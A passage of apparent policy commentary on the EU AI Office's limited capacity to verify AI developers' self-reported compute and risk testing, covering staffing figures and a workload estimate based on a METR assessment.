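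As the letter says, the system depends on trusting developers to calculate their own compute, decide which tests to run and set their own limits on acceptable risk. If a developer reported 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that had taken 1.2 × 10^25, it would escape the systemic-risk duties, and outside estimates of compute are too rough to expose a difference that small. The Office could discover the truth from training records or from an employee, and it has opened separate reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. The threat of a fine for misleading answers should also discourage lying, but it does less to discourage a developer from choosing easy tests.

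Verification requires staff. According to Politis, the two AI Office units that deal with compliance and the most advanced models employ 71 people in total, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027. The scientific panel has 60 experts. Pour Demain, which campaigns for strict enforcement and was one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is not excessive for a body that also has to supervise chatbots and AI built into the largest online platforms.

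METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which examined one question at one cooperative company, took about 27 person-weeks. If the Office reviewed four dangers at each of ten developers in the same way, the 40 reviews would take about 1,100 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, that would occupy 25 people full-time for a year, or about a third of the two units' current staff. Many of the units' staff are likely to be lawyers or policy specialists who could not do the technical work.

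The Office can therefore investigate a few serious cases thoroughly, but it can't routinely check every developer's claims in this depth. Outside experts could do some of the testing, although many of the best evaluators already work with the developers. With its current staff, the Office would probably achieve more by fully checking a few randomly chosen claims each year, so that developers couldn't predict which ones it would inspect.
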